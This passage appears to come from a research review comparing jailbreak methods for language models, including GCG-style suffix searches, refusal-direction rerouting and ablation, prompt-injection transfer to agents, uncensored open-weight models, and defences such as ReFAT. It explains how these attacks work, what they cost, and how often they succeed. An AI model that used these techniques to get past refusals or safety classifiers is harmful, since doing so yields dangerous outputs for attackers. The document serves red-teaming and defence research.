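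When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which a phrase check could count as a success. The experiment shows that a model can lose the ability to refuse and still fail to give a usable harmful answer. Because these models were damaged, it does not show that a suffix disrupts the same weights in an intact model.

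Akar's results fit this distinction but do not show which of these explanations applies to his suffixes. A change of topic, a hedged answer and incoherent text would all count as successes under a phrase check but as failures under a harm classifier, and each could have a different cause.

### Scoring the whole answer during the search

If the activations before the answer are a poor guide to harm, a search can score the answer instead. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a black-box attack that does this. The attack makes small changes to a request's wording, has the target model answer each version, and keeps the prompts whose answers score highest for harmfulness. To limit topic drift, it discards versions that lose the request's key words.

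The scores come from HarmSig, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 29,744 answers from jailbreak attempts, labeling each answer with the average score from three larger models. HarmSig scores answers between 0 and 1, so the search can rank a detailed harmful answer above a cautious one even if neither is a refusal.

To test the effect of this score, they changed only what guided the search. The table shows the results for 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

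| Score guiding the search | Successes by HarmBench classifier | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 1 | 0.06 |
| Share of the request's words in the answer | 2 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 8 | 0.25 |
| Harmfulness of the full answer | 59 | 0.79 |

This is strong evidence that the harmfulness of the answer guides this kind of search better than the probability of an agreeable opening does. The advantage may be smaller for GCG, because ECHO, like LatentBreak, makes only small changes to ordinary words.

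Another concern is that ECHO can search up to 1,000 answers per request and keep the most harmful, since repeated sampling can be effective on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each unchanged request, the StrongREJECT-style judge counted a success on 25 of 50 requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated.

Wu and colleagues' other tests suggest that most of the gain comes from how the score guides the search, rather than from picking the best answer at the end. They ran simulated annealing, a search that sometimes moves to a worse prompt, with the same harmfulness scores and number of answers. It also kept track of the best prompt found, but succeeded on only 5 of 100 requests. A simplified version of their own search, which develops several good prompts in parallel, succeeded on 48.

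The highest published success rates for ECHO still count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. On Gemma 3 12B, ECHO succeeded on 81.5% of requests when it could use any of 25 saved prompts, but on 52.7% with only one. FlipAttack, which transforms the text in a fixed way and does no search, reached 65.0% on the same model.

A search guided by a harm score might also favor answers that the scorer wrongly rates as harmful. To check, two people rated 200 of ECHO's single-prompt answers without seeing the automatic scores. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successful, close to the HarmBench classifier's 71.0%. Most of ECHO's successes are therefore unlikely to be classifier errors.

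ECHO's experiments compare answer scores with an output target. They do not include a search guided by activations, so they do not directly measure how an internal target would perform in the same search.

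## How much computation the internal target saves

Winninger and colleagues present speed as a main advantage of searching with an internal target. They report that rerouting with probes took 0.1 to 4 minutes per jailbreak, depending on the model. The same table lists 2,181 to 5,610 minutes for nanoGCG, their output-based baseline, but these figures appear to be in seconds. The speedup is therefore almost certainly far smaller than the 18,700 times the table implies for Llama 3.2 1B.

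### A column in the wrong unit

Another table in the paper gives the time for one nanoGCG attempt. Dividing the larger figures by 60 comes close to reproducing it.

| Model | Listed as minutes | Divided by 60 | Minutes per attempt in the other table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2,181 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5,610 | 94 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,347 | 56 | 54 |

Reading the larger figures as minutes per successful jailbreak, with failed attempts included, doesn't explain the 2,181 for Qwen. nanoGCG succeeded on about 81% of its attempts there, so it took about 43 minutes per success. That reading does fit the infinity sign for Llama 3.2 3B, where nanoGCG never succeeded.

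The number of attempts also makes the larger figures implausible. Winninger and colleagues ran nanoGCG 245 times on Llama 3.2 1B, which would have taken one GPU more than two and a half years at 5,610 minutes per run, compared with 16 days at 94 minutes per run.

With the corrected unit, an attempt on Llama 3.2 1B took 94 minutes with nanoGCG and 0.3 minutes with rerouting, a ratio of about 310. Rounding alone makes this ratio somewhat uncertain, since 0.3 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35.

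### Cost per success

Time per attempt ignores failures and preparation. A fuller measure is the average cost of one success:

$$C = \frac{F/N + t}{p}$$

$F$ is the one-time preparation time, $N$ is the number of requests attacked, $t$ is the time per attempt and $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The next table leaves out preparation time and treats the rerouting times as times per attempt.

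| Model | Rerouting, minutes per attempt | nanoGCG, minutes per attempt | Ratio | Rerouting, minutes per success | nanoGCG, minutes per success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | 35 | 350 | 0.11 | 43 | 390 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 94 | 310 | 0.34 | 1,770 | 5,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 117 | 117 | 1.25 | no successes | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 54 | 13 | 4.8 | 268 | 56 |

The ratio of 5,200 on the smaller Llama comes mostly from nanoGCG's failures. It succeeded only 13 times in 245 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 9%, and its computing time per success between about 1,000 and 3,300 minutes.

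Rerouting also needs trained probes. Winninger and colleagues put the training at 15 minutes on average, much longer than an attack, but an attacker can reuse the probes for every request to the same model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the saving therefore depends on how many requests share the cost:

| Requests attacked | Rerouting, minutes per success | nanoGCG's cost relative to rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 100 times |
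| 10 | 2.0 | 870 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 3,500 times |

Even for a single request, rerouting takes far less computation. These figures exclude the work of writing the matched requests and choosing which layers to target. Winninger and colleagues say that the many settings make the attack hard to perform, so finding good settings may take substantial time.

On Gemma 2 2B the saving is much smaller, at about 13-fold per attempt and 56-fold per success. If each nanoGCG attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 89% of requests, but the observed figure was 53%. Some requests must therefore be much harder than others, and a success on those would take far longer than the average of 268 minutes.

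A stricter judge lowers $p$, so each success takes longer. In the run on Llama 3.2 1B where 92 of 160 candidate suffixes worked, only 10 got a perfect score. If rerouting's 88% success rate fell in the same proportion, to about 10%, each success would take 3.1 minutes. nanoGCG would still take about 570 times as long per success, assuming its success rate stayed the same. A stricter judge would probably lower that rate too.

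The margin on Gemma is smaller. Rerouting would lose its whole advantage if its success rate fell to 1.5% while nanoGCG's stayed at 20%. Akar's *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports a large drop in an equal-budget comparison on Gemma, where the steering variant of rerouting had 22 successes by the phrase check but only one by the HarmBench classifier, while GCG fell from eight to three.

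### Where the saving comes from

Rerouting differs from nanoGCG in several ways besides its internal target. On Llama 3.2 1B, Winninger and colleagues ran nanoGCG for 500 to 600 steps at roughly ten seconds per step. A complete rerouting search took about 18 seconds, less time than two nanoGCG steps, so its steps must have been much faster as well as fewer.

Some of that saving comes from running only part of the model. An output target needs the probabilities computed after the last layer, whereas a search with an internal target can stop at the last layer it targets. Some of the attacks used only a third of the model, which cuts the computation for each pass by about two thirds. This saving does depend on having an internal target, but it shrinks when the last target is late in the model. In the experiment where three targets gave a 100% success rate, the last target was so near the end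 that stopping there saved at most an eighth of the computation.

Shorter suffixes also reduce computation. The nanoGCG suffixes had 25 to 35 tokens, while rerouting could succeed with three. An output target also requires the model to process the target opening. If the request and template take up 50 tokens and the target opening 15, an output-based search with a 30-token suffix processes 95 tokens per pass, while rerouting with a three-token suffix processes 53. If rerouting also runs only a third of the model, each pass takes about five times less computation, which is a large saving but far less than 310-fold.

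A three-token suffix also leaves a tenth as many swaps to search as a 30-token one. But it has fewer ways to influence the model, which could make the search harder. Winninger and colleagues did not report nanoGCG results with three-token suffixes, which would have shown how much suffix length matters.

The number of candidates tested at each step affects the amount of computation more directly. The nanoGCG runs tested about 800 to 1,000, compared with 128 in the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues and 256 in those by Xu and colleagues. These tests account for most of the computation, so the baseline used a lot of it, though testing more candidates can also find better swaps.

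Rerouting also keeps several promising suffixes. When the search stalls, it sets the current best one aside and continues from another. One 16-second run produced 160 suffixes this way, and an attacker needs only one that works. nanoGCG also keeps a buffer of earlier candidates but uses it differently, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of this difference.

The rest of the saving may come from the internal target itself, perhaps because its loss is easier to minimise. More controlled experiments suggest a much smaller benefit. With equal numbers of steps, Akar's internal target produced twice as many successes as GCG on Gemma and slightly fewer on Qwen. Ben-Tov and colleagues also matched the computation, but they added their attention target to GCG's usual loss rather than replacing it. Their suffixes worked on about twice as many requests as GCG's on Gemma and more than four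 times as many on Llama.

*Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms written by AI agents, compares 33 existing methods, giving each the same suffix length and number of arithmetic operations. The task is to make a model output a random string of tokens, and lower loss is better. GCG's average loss across five models was 4.43. A variant that rewards attention to the suffix reached 3.76, but one with an added loss on intermediate activations did worse than GCG, at 4.92. The model has no reason to refuse a random string, so these results are weak evidence about refusal directions, but they show that adding an internal term does not always speed up a search.

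### A 33-fold speedup with an output target

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes attacks on the refusal direction, but the 33-fold speedup over GCG that it reports comes from a separate method, Soft-GCG, which does not use the refusal direction or any other internal target. On the same hardware, GCG took 81 minutes and Soft-GCG took about 2.5.

Soft-GCG changes how the search moves through possible suffixes. Instead of swapping one token for another, it lets each position hold a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

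$$\tilde s_i = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a list of adjustable scores, one for each token that could fill position $i$. The random noise $g_i$ helps the search avoid getting stuck, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread across the tokens. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Because this average changes smoothly with the scores, ordinary gradient descent can improve all the positions at once.

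The search has to end with text rather than a mixture of tokens, so it gradually lowers the temperature until one token dominates each position. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and there is no noise, the mixture is 73% the first token at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.2. At the end, Soft-GCG keeps the highest-scoring token at each position.

Soft-GCG still uses an output loss, based on the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". It saves computation by no longer testing candidates one by one. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a backward pass as about two forward passes, so a Soft-GCG step is equivalent to about three forward passes, and a GCG step with 128 candidates to about 131. The predicted saving is therefore 44-fold. Cakar, Guan and Kehe measured a saving of about 43-fold in runs of 500 steps.

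They judged Soft-GCG only by a phrase check and, in the long runs, made only one suffix for each configuration, so how much computation it needs per harmful answer is unknown. Relaxing the tokens into mixtures also doesn't guarantee a good search. In *Claudini*'s comparison, GBDA, an older method that uses the same kind of mixture, had an average loss of 11.01, much worse than GCG's 4.43.

The same mixtures could also be used with an internal target, such as a loss on the refusal direction, because that loss also has a gradient. A researcher who compared this combination with ordinary GCG would credit the internal target with computation saved by the search method.

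### Faster output-based searches

Other work from 2026 also made output-based searches faster. TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, starts by penalising refusals that appear after the target opening:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(y^{*}\mid q,s) + \alpha \log p(r\mid q,s,y^{*})$$

Here $q$ is the request, $s$ the suffix, $y^{*}$ the target opening and $r$ a refusal the model gave earlier to the same request. The constant $\alpha$ weights the penalty. Once the model produces the target opening, a second loss penalises its current continuation, which steers the search away from answers that only look harmful. TAO-Attack also ranks token swaps differently from GCG. It first looks for swaps that point in the direction of steepest decrease in the loss, then considers the size of each change.

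Xu and colleagues compared an attack using the internal target with the improved GCG of Jia and colleagues, giving both the same starting suffix and at most 1,000 steps. They judged the results using a phrase check, GPT-4 and human review. The minutes in the table are approximate because they are the average number of steps multiplied by the time per step, which Xu and colleagues measured separately.

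| Model | Jia and colleagues: success | Steps | Minutes | TAO-Attack: success | Steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 604 | 57 | 92% | 305 | 31–36 |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 406 | 39 | 100% | 86 | 9–10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 66 | 6 | 100% | 21 | 2–2.5 |

An output-based search took two or three minutes on Qwen2.5 7B, even though the model is more than twice as large as any that Winninger and colleagues attacked. Xu and colleagues used a powerful data-centre GPU, so the times are not directly comparable. Still, searches with an output target need not take hours.

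Most of TAO-Attack's gain seems to come from its refusal penalty. Changing only how the search ranks swaps raised success from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 687 to 620. Adding the penalty and dropping a target template that made the model call its own answer harmful raised success to 100% and cut the average to 261 steps. Because these last two changes were made together, some of the improvement may come from dropping the template. Still, a search can apparently benefit from suppressing refusal without reading any activations.

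In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep GCG's method of choosing swaps but divide the search differently. Their method, BOSS, runs several short searches, continues the most promising ones and picks the final suffix from all the results. It scores suffixes partly on the requests with the highest losses, because the average loss can be low while the hardest requests remain unsolved.

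On Llama-2 7B, BOSS reduced GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes and raised its success rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, from 43.7% to 78.7%. It also reduced the search times of two improved versions of GCG, from 410 to 172 minutes and from 340 to 166. The gain in time is harder to interpret than the gain in success, because searches with and without BOSS both made 500 updates, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain why BOSS's updates should take less than half as long. A caption in their appendix also describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

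Each of these long searches produced one suffix for many requests, which greatly reduces the search time per success. GCG's suffix worked on 43.7% of 200 test requests, or one success per 5.4 minutes of search. BOSS took 1.2 minutes per success. The prompts also told the model how to begin its answer, and the model and hardware differed from those in the rerouting experiments. Even so, the gap between 5.4 minutes and nanoGCG's 1,770 minutes on a much smaller model shows that search time per success depends heavily on whether an attacker can reuse a suffix. A comparison that divides probe training time among many requests should also divide the search time for a shared suffix.

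Tuning can matter as much as a new algorithm. In *Claudini*, an automatic search for better settings lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, the same loss that TAO-Attack's method of choosing swaps reached with its default settings. The best algorithms written by the AI agents reached 1.85, mostly by combining and tuning parts of earlier methods. On a safety classifier from OpenAI, a similar process reached a success rate of 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing method. All of these searches used output targets, so the baseline for any new internal target is now much stronger than the GCG of 2023.

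### A fair comparison

To measure how much computation an internal target saves, researchers would need to run the same search twice and change only the loss. Both runs should use the same models, requests, starting suffixes and suffix lengths, and equal tuning effort. A second pair of runs could replace token swaps with mixtures, to show whether the internal target helps with each kind of search.

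The budget must also be large enough for the baseline to work. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), a paper on removing refusal by a direct edit, reports a 5% success rate for GCG on Llama-3.1-8B after 100 steps. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps in the original GCG work, so the low rate may be due more to the short search than to GCG itself.

Minutes depend on the hardware and on how well researchers have written the code. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about $2NL$ of them, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens. For a GCG step that tests $B$ candidates, they estimate

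$$c = (B+3)\cdot 2NL + 2NL_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

The three terms cover the search, the model's answer and the judge's reading of that answer. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the answer, $N_J$ is the size of the judge and $L_J$ is the length of the text the judge reads. For an internal target, $N$ in the search term would include only the parameters up to the last targeted layer.

The judge can account for most of the computation in a fast attack on a small model. Suppose a judge with 8 billion parameters processes 500 tokens for each answer. That takes 8 trillion operations, the same as 40 passes of a 1-billion-parameter model over a 100-token prompt. By the same formula, a search that used 1/310 of the computation of a 500-step GCG search on that model would take about as many operations as judging five answers. An attacker checking dozens of candidate suffixes would therefore use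 far more computation on judging than on searching.

Some researchers already count computation more fully. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), which describes an attack that uses a model's internal structure, reports operations per successful attack, including the passes needed to find the relevant attention heads. It counts every pass even when many run together in a batch, because batching reduces running time but not computation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, records forward passes, running time and arithmetic operations separately. It also checks that typed text can reproduce the tokens a search finds, since some suffixes work only as token sequences.

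The baseline should also include sampling more answers from the model. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts the computation used for both searching and sampling, and finds that existing attacks produce more harmful answers with less computation when they sample more. An attack using an internal target could outperform GCG at the same number of steps but still do worse than a shorter GCG search with more samples.

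Finally, the comparison should also be run on larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version. Winninger and colleagues timed rerouting only on models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its time per attempt varied 40-fold among them, compared with about threefold for nanoGCG. Those times are too few and too uneven to predict how long rerouting would take on a larger model.

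## Transfer to other models and who gains from these attacks

A search with an internal target needs a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can also edit them. The search is therefore most useful to an attacker if a prompt found on an open model also works on a closed one. Researchers call this transfer, and their results for internal targets conflict.

### Transfer between small open models

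Winninger and colleagues tested their rerouting suffixes on models other than the one they had used to find them. The table gives the success rates in percent, and the last row is for requests without a suffix.

| Model used for the search | Tested on Gemma 2 2B | Tested on Llama 3.2 3B | Tested on Llama 3.2 1B | Tested on Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | – | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | – | 0 | 13 |
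| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 16 | – | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11 | 0 | 0 | – |
| No suffix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The highest rate was 33%, and six of the 12 pairs showed no transfer. The figures for Qwen also overstate transfer, because Qwen answered 12% of harmful requests without any suffix. Suffixes from the larger Llama raised that rate only to 13%, and with suffixes from Gemma it was below 12%. Winninger and colleagues call the transfer "extremely poor" and attribute it to how narrowly the attack is targeted. Different models don't share a coordinate system for their activations, so there is no particular reason to expect a suffix that moves one model's activations across a boundary to do the same in another.

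In the thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar optimised each suffix on many requests at once and tried it only on models from the same family, which should have made transfer easier. On the models used for the search, the HarmBench classifier classified 35% to 65% of the answers to the training requests as harmful. On the related models, the rate was 10% or less in seven of ten tests, about the same as for the thesis's main models with no suffix. The other three tests used suffixes optimised on Qwen3 1.7B, which reached 32% and 40% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 25% in one of two tests on Qwen3 4B.

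Suffixes for German answers transferred much better, with rates of 60% to 95% in four of five tests, but only 5% in the fifth, on Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, the rate on that model rose to 100%. The rewritten suffix is probably a plain instruction to answer in German that any model can follow. Rewriting didn't help the suffixes meant to prevent refusals. They still succeeded on at most 10% of requests to Gemma 2 9B, because a plain instruction isn't enough to stop a model from refusing when it has been trained to refuse.

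### High transfer to GPT models

Huang and colleagues report far higher success rates for IRIS, their attack, which adds a refusal penalty to an output target. They ran every search on Llama-3 and tested the resulting prompts on closed models. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak template and repeatedly alters and recombines versions of it. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 new AdvBench requests.

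| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 60 | 56 | 14 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 86 | 76 | 52 |

AutoDAN with IRIS also reached 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

Much of the success on GPT-4o came from AutoDAN's readable template. AutoDAN reached 56% without IRIS, while GCG reached only 22% with IRIS. But IRIS improved both kinds of search on all four models. Adding it to AutoDAN raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 56% to 76%, or ten more requests out of 50. The gains were larger on GPT-4, from 14% to 52%, and on o3-mini, from 28% to 66%. IRIS also changes the target answer, so the refusal penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

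Each figure in the table comes from the best of 50 prompts. Huang and colleagues made one prompt for each of 50 training requests, chose the prompt that worked on the most training requests, and tested it on new requests. For o1-mini, they report 2,500 attempts, which matches 50 prompts tried on 50 requests. Of these, 538 succeeded, a filter in front of the model blocked 1,023, and the model refused 939. The average prompt therefore worked about 22% of the time, while the best one worked 54% of the time.

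Huang and colleagues define the best prompt separately for each pair of source and target models. An attacker using that definition would also need 2,500 answers from the closed model before starting the attack, and the company running the model might notice.

Selection can't explain the whole conflict, though. Huang and colleagues also tested each GCG suffix from Llama-3 on the single request it was made for, without choosing the best suffix. Those made with IRIS succeeded on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 90% to each of two Mistral models, compared with 8% to 44% for plain GCG. The IRIS suffixes succeeded on only 8% of requests to Llama-2, so success depends heavily on the target model.

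The choice of judge doesn't explain the conflict either. Huang and colleagues scored the AdvBench results with Llama Guard 2, but they scored a further test on 200 HarmBench requests with both Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier. The HarmBench classifier gave the higher rate on four of five models, including GPT-4o (56%, against 44% from Llama Guard 2). Changing the requests had a larger effect, since Llama Guard 2 had given 76% for GPT-4o on AdvBench.

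IRIS and rerouting also differ in several ways that no experiment has tested separately. IRIS keeps an output target, penalises the refusal direction at every layer, and ran on a larger source model. Rerouting has no output target and acts on a few chosen layers, so its suffixes may depend more on details of the source model.

### Better transfer without an internal target

Changing the search can also improve transfer without an internal target. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that GCG's loss is too strict because it rewards only one exact wording of the answer's opening. A prompt that satisfies it may depend on quirks of the source model. They wrote the desired opening into the prompt as an explicit instruction and computed the loss on only the first few tokens of that opening.

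With Llama-3-8B as the source, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. The HarmBench classifier judged success, and the rates are averages over three runs, not results from the best of 50 suffixes. Most of the gain came from the written instruction, which alone raised the average to 44.8%. Shortening the loss without the instruction lowered the average to 14.1%.

This fits the AutoDAN results, where readable text also accounted for much of the transfer to other models. Transfer to GPT-4 was still weak, with the model giving harmful answers to 13.5% of requests, compared with 5.8% for the baseline version of GCG.

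### Newer closed models

The GPT models in these experiments are now old. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested transfer to newer models, using GCG with an output target. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a message. A program could check this without a judge model.

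They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B and kept only those that worked on that model at least once. The table gives success rates in percent for strings fitted to one task and for strings fitted to many tasks at once.

| Target model | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
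| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but lost nearly all of it on other models. This is the best evidence here on newer closed models, but it is indirect, because a model may treat suspicious text in an email differently from a request typed by its user, and an internal target might transfer better or worse than GCG's output target. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still, isn't comparable with these figures because it comes from a different kind of test.

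Attacking GPT-5 directly worked better than transferring strings to it. Hofer and colleagues had a model write injections and revise them after seeing GPT-5's responses, which doesn't require access to GPT-5's weights. This succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for transferred strings in the main experiment. On 30% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded, so an attacker who keeps trying could succeed on more than 4.7% of tasks.

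*SlotGCG* (2026) reports a contrary result for an attack that spreads its adversarial tokens over several positions in a request instead of adding them all at the end. The researchers optimised the tokens on Vicuna-7B with an output target and report transfer at least as good as GCG's original results. But they chose target models to match the original GCG evaluation, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack transfers to current systems.

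### Does size protect a model?

Larger models sometimes resist these attacks better, but the evidence doesn't show that size is the reason. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe ran Soft-GCG, their fast search over mixtures of tokens, on four sizes of Gemma 3 and counted successes with a phrase check.

| Gemma 3 model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100% |
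| 1 billion | 58% |
| 4 billion | 34% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The first figure means little, because the smallest model's output had become incoherent. The last figure may reflect the limit of 500 steps per search, since a larger model may need more. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needs much more computation on larger versions of Qwen2.5, which makes this explanation plausible.

Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens also makes the search harder, because Soft-GCG adjusts a score for every token at every position. All sizes of Gemma 3 have the same vocabulary, so vocabulary alone can't explain why attacks succeeded less often on larger models. But it makes Gemma harder to compare with other families, such as Llama 3, whose vocabulary is half as large. Safety training may also differ between models, and Cakar, Guan and Kehe say they could not separate its effect from that of vocabulary.

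The researchers suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. These results can't show whether this is true, because Soft-GCG doesn't use the refusal direction. They ran their searches with an internal target only on Llama-2-7B.

Attack success can vary as much between models of similar size as between the smallest and largest Gemma. Yang and colleagues' prompts, developed on Llama-3-8B, succeeded on about 88% of requests to Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B, but on 11% of requests to Gemma-7B. For GCG attacks run directly on the target model, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports success rates of 5% on Llama-3-8B and 77% on a Mistral model, and attributes the gap to Llama's stronger safety training. A fair test of how size affects attack success would compare models with the same safety training and use a larger search budget for larger models.

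### What an attacker gains from a prompt search

Someone who has a model's weights usually has little reason to search for jailbreak prompts. Editing out the refusal direction costs a few dollars even for a large model, and then works on every request without a suffix. On Llama-2-7B, ablating the direction produced far more harmful answers than any of the suffixes Cakar, Guan and Kehe found. Fine-tuning is another option, and may work on the newer models that resist ablation of a single direction.

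A prompt search does have the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. Editing them may damage the model's other abilities, and some people can run a model but aren't allowed to change it. For example, a company may host an open-weight model and let customers send it only text. An attacker could download the same model, run the search on that copy and send the resulting prompt to the hosted one, so the prompt would not need to transfer between models.

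The hosted copy may still have a different system prompt, which can matter a lot. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN succeeded on 32% of requests without a safety system prompt and on none with one. The company may also filter inputs and outputs. An attacker with enough hardware could avoid both obstacles by running an edited copy, so this route mainly helps people who can't run the model themselves.

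A transferable prompt would be more useful against closed models, because the attacker could get answers from a system more capable than any open model. But the attacker would have to know that the prompt transfers, and evidence from newer models suggests that it usually won't, so attackers are often better off querying the closed model directly.

Attackers who have a model's weights may still gain little from the gradients that GCG uses. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based choice of tokens with random choices and kept the rest of the search. On two groups of agent tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the ordinary version about 25%. They tested only one small model, with an output target, so gradients could still help more with an internal target.

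Developers of closed models have the weights, so unlike outside attackers, they can run searches with internal targets directly on the model they want to test instead of depending on transfer. They also have a reason to search for prompts rather than edit the weights, since their users can send prompts but can't edit the model.

### Open models released with refusal removed

Published counts suggest that editing and fine-tuning are already common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed a major public site for sharing models and found 3,471 original models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original, which people can run more easily on ordinary computers.

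The makers of these altered models used several methods, including fine-tuning and editing refusal directions. In November 2025, many began using a tool that automates the edits to refusal directions, so they no longer needed to understand a model's internals. Output rose from about 89 original models a month to 338, and the tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. In practice, research on refusal directions has helped people remove refusals mainly by editing the weights. But the survey covered only altered models, so it doesn't measure how often people use prompt searches.

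The counts are approximate. 10a Labs found candidates by searching for keywords and checking the pages of known producers, then had GPT-5 classify them, without human checks of its accuracy. The counts are of repositories, which may contain duplicate weights, and they exclude private collections and other sharing sites. They also include models because they are described as uncensored, and don't measure how well the edits worked. For that, 10a Labs cites a 2025 study of 8,608 such models by Sokhansanj, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

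The survey also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend these models. The classifier labelled a quarter of the projects explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest ambiguous. These figures count projects, not attacks, so they don't measure how much harm the models have caused.

Removing a model from the site may do little to limit access once copies exist. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. One of them disappeared from the site after the survey, but 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models remain available elsewhere.

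Young faced the same problem when deciding which edited models to release. Other people had already published versions with refusal removed for nine of the base models in the study, including Gemma 2 27B. Young still withheld the study's edited versions of Gemma 2 27B because its terms forbid attempts to get around its safety filters.

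## Defences built on the same internal structure

Developers can also use the refusal direction to make a model harder to jailbreak. They can train the model to keep refusing when an attack disturbs its activations, or read the activations while it runs and block requests that look like jailbreaks. Both defences can cause more refusals of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate alone does not show that a defence is useful. Researchers often measure these refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

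### Training with the refusal direction removed

Adversarial training means attacking a model during its training and teaching it to refuse anyway. Searching for attack text at every step is slow. R2D2, which runs GCG during training, takes about 2,566 times as many forward passes as ordinary refusal training. Latent adversarial training instead uses gradients to find a change to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

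In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT, which replaces the gradient search with ablation of the refusal direction. They first tested whether real attacks depend on this direction, using successful prompts from four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. When they reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average for harmful requests without an attack, most of the attacks stopped working.

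Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks of many kinds work by suppressing the refusal direction. All four attacks moved the activations away from refusal, which supports the conclusion. The reset experiment is weaker evidence, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga. Restoring it might therefore block an attack that works in some other way.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without the direction:

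$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log f\big(y\mid H'(x)\big)-(1-p)\log f\big(y\mid H(x)\big)-\log f\big(y_u\mid H(x_u)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $y$ is a refusal of the harmful request $x$, and $y_u$ is a helpful answer to the harmless request $x_u$. $H(x)$ is the model's activations, and $H'(x)$ is the same activations after ablation. The constant $p$ is the probability of ablating the direction for a harmful request. The researchers recomputed the direction every few steps because it shifts as the weights change.

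The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The attack columns give success rates in percent, averaged over three harm classifiers, and the XSTest column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | XSTest answered | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
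| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
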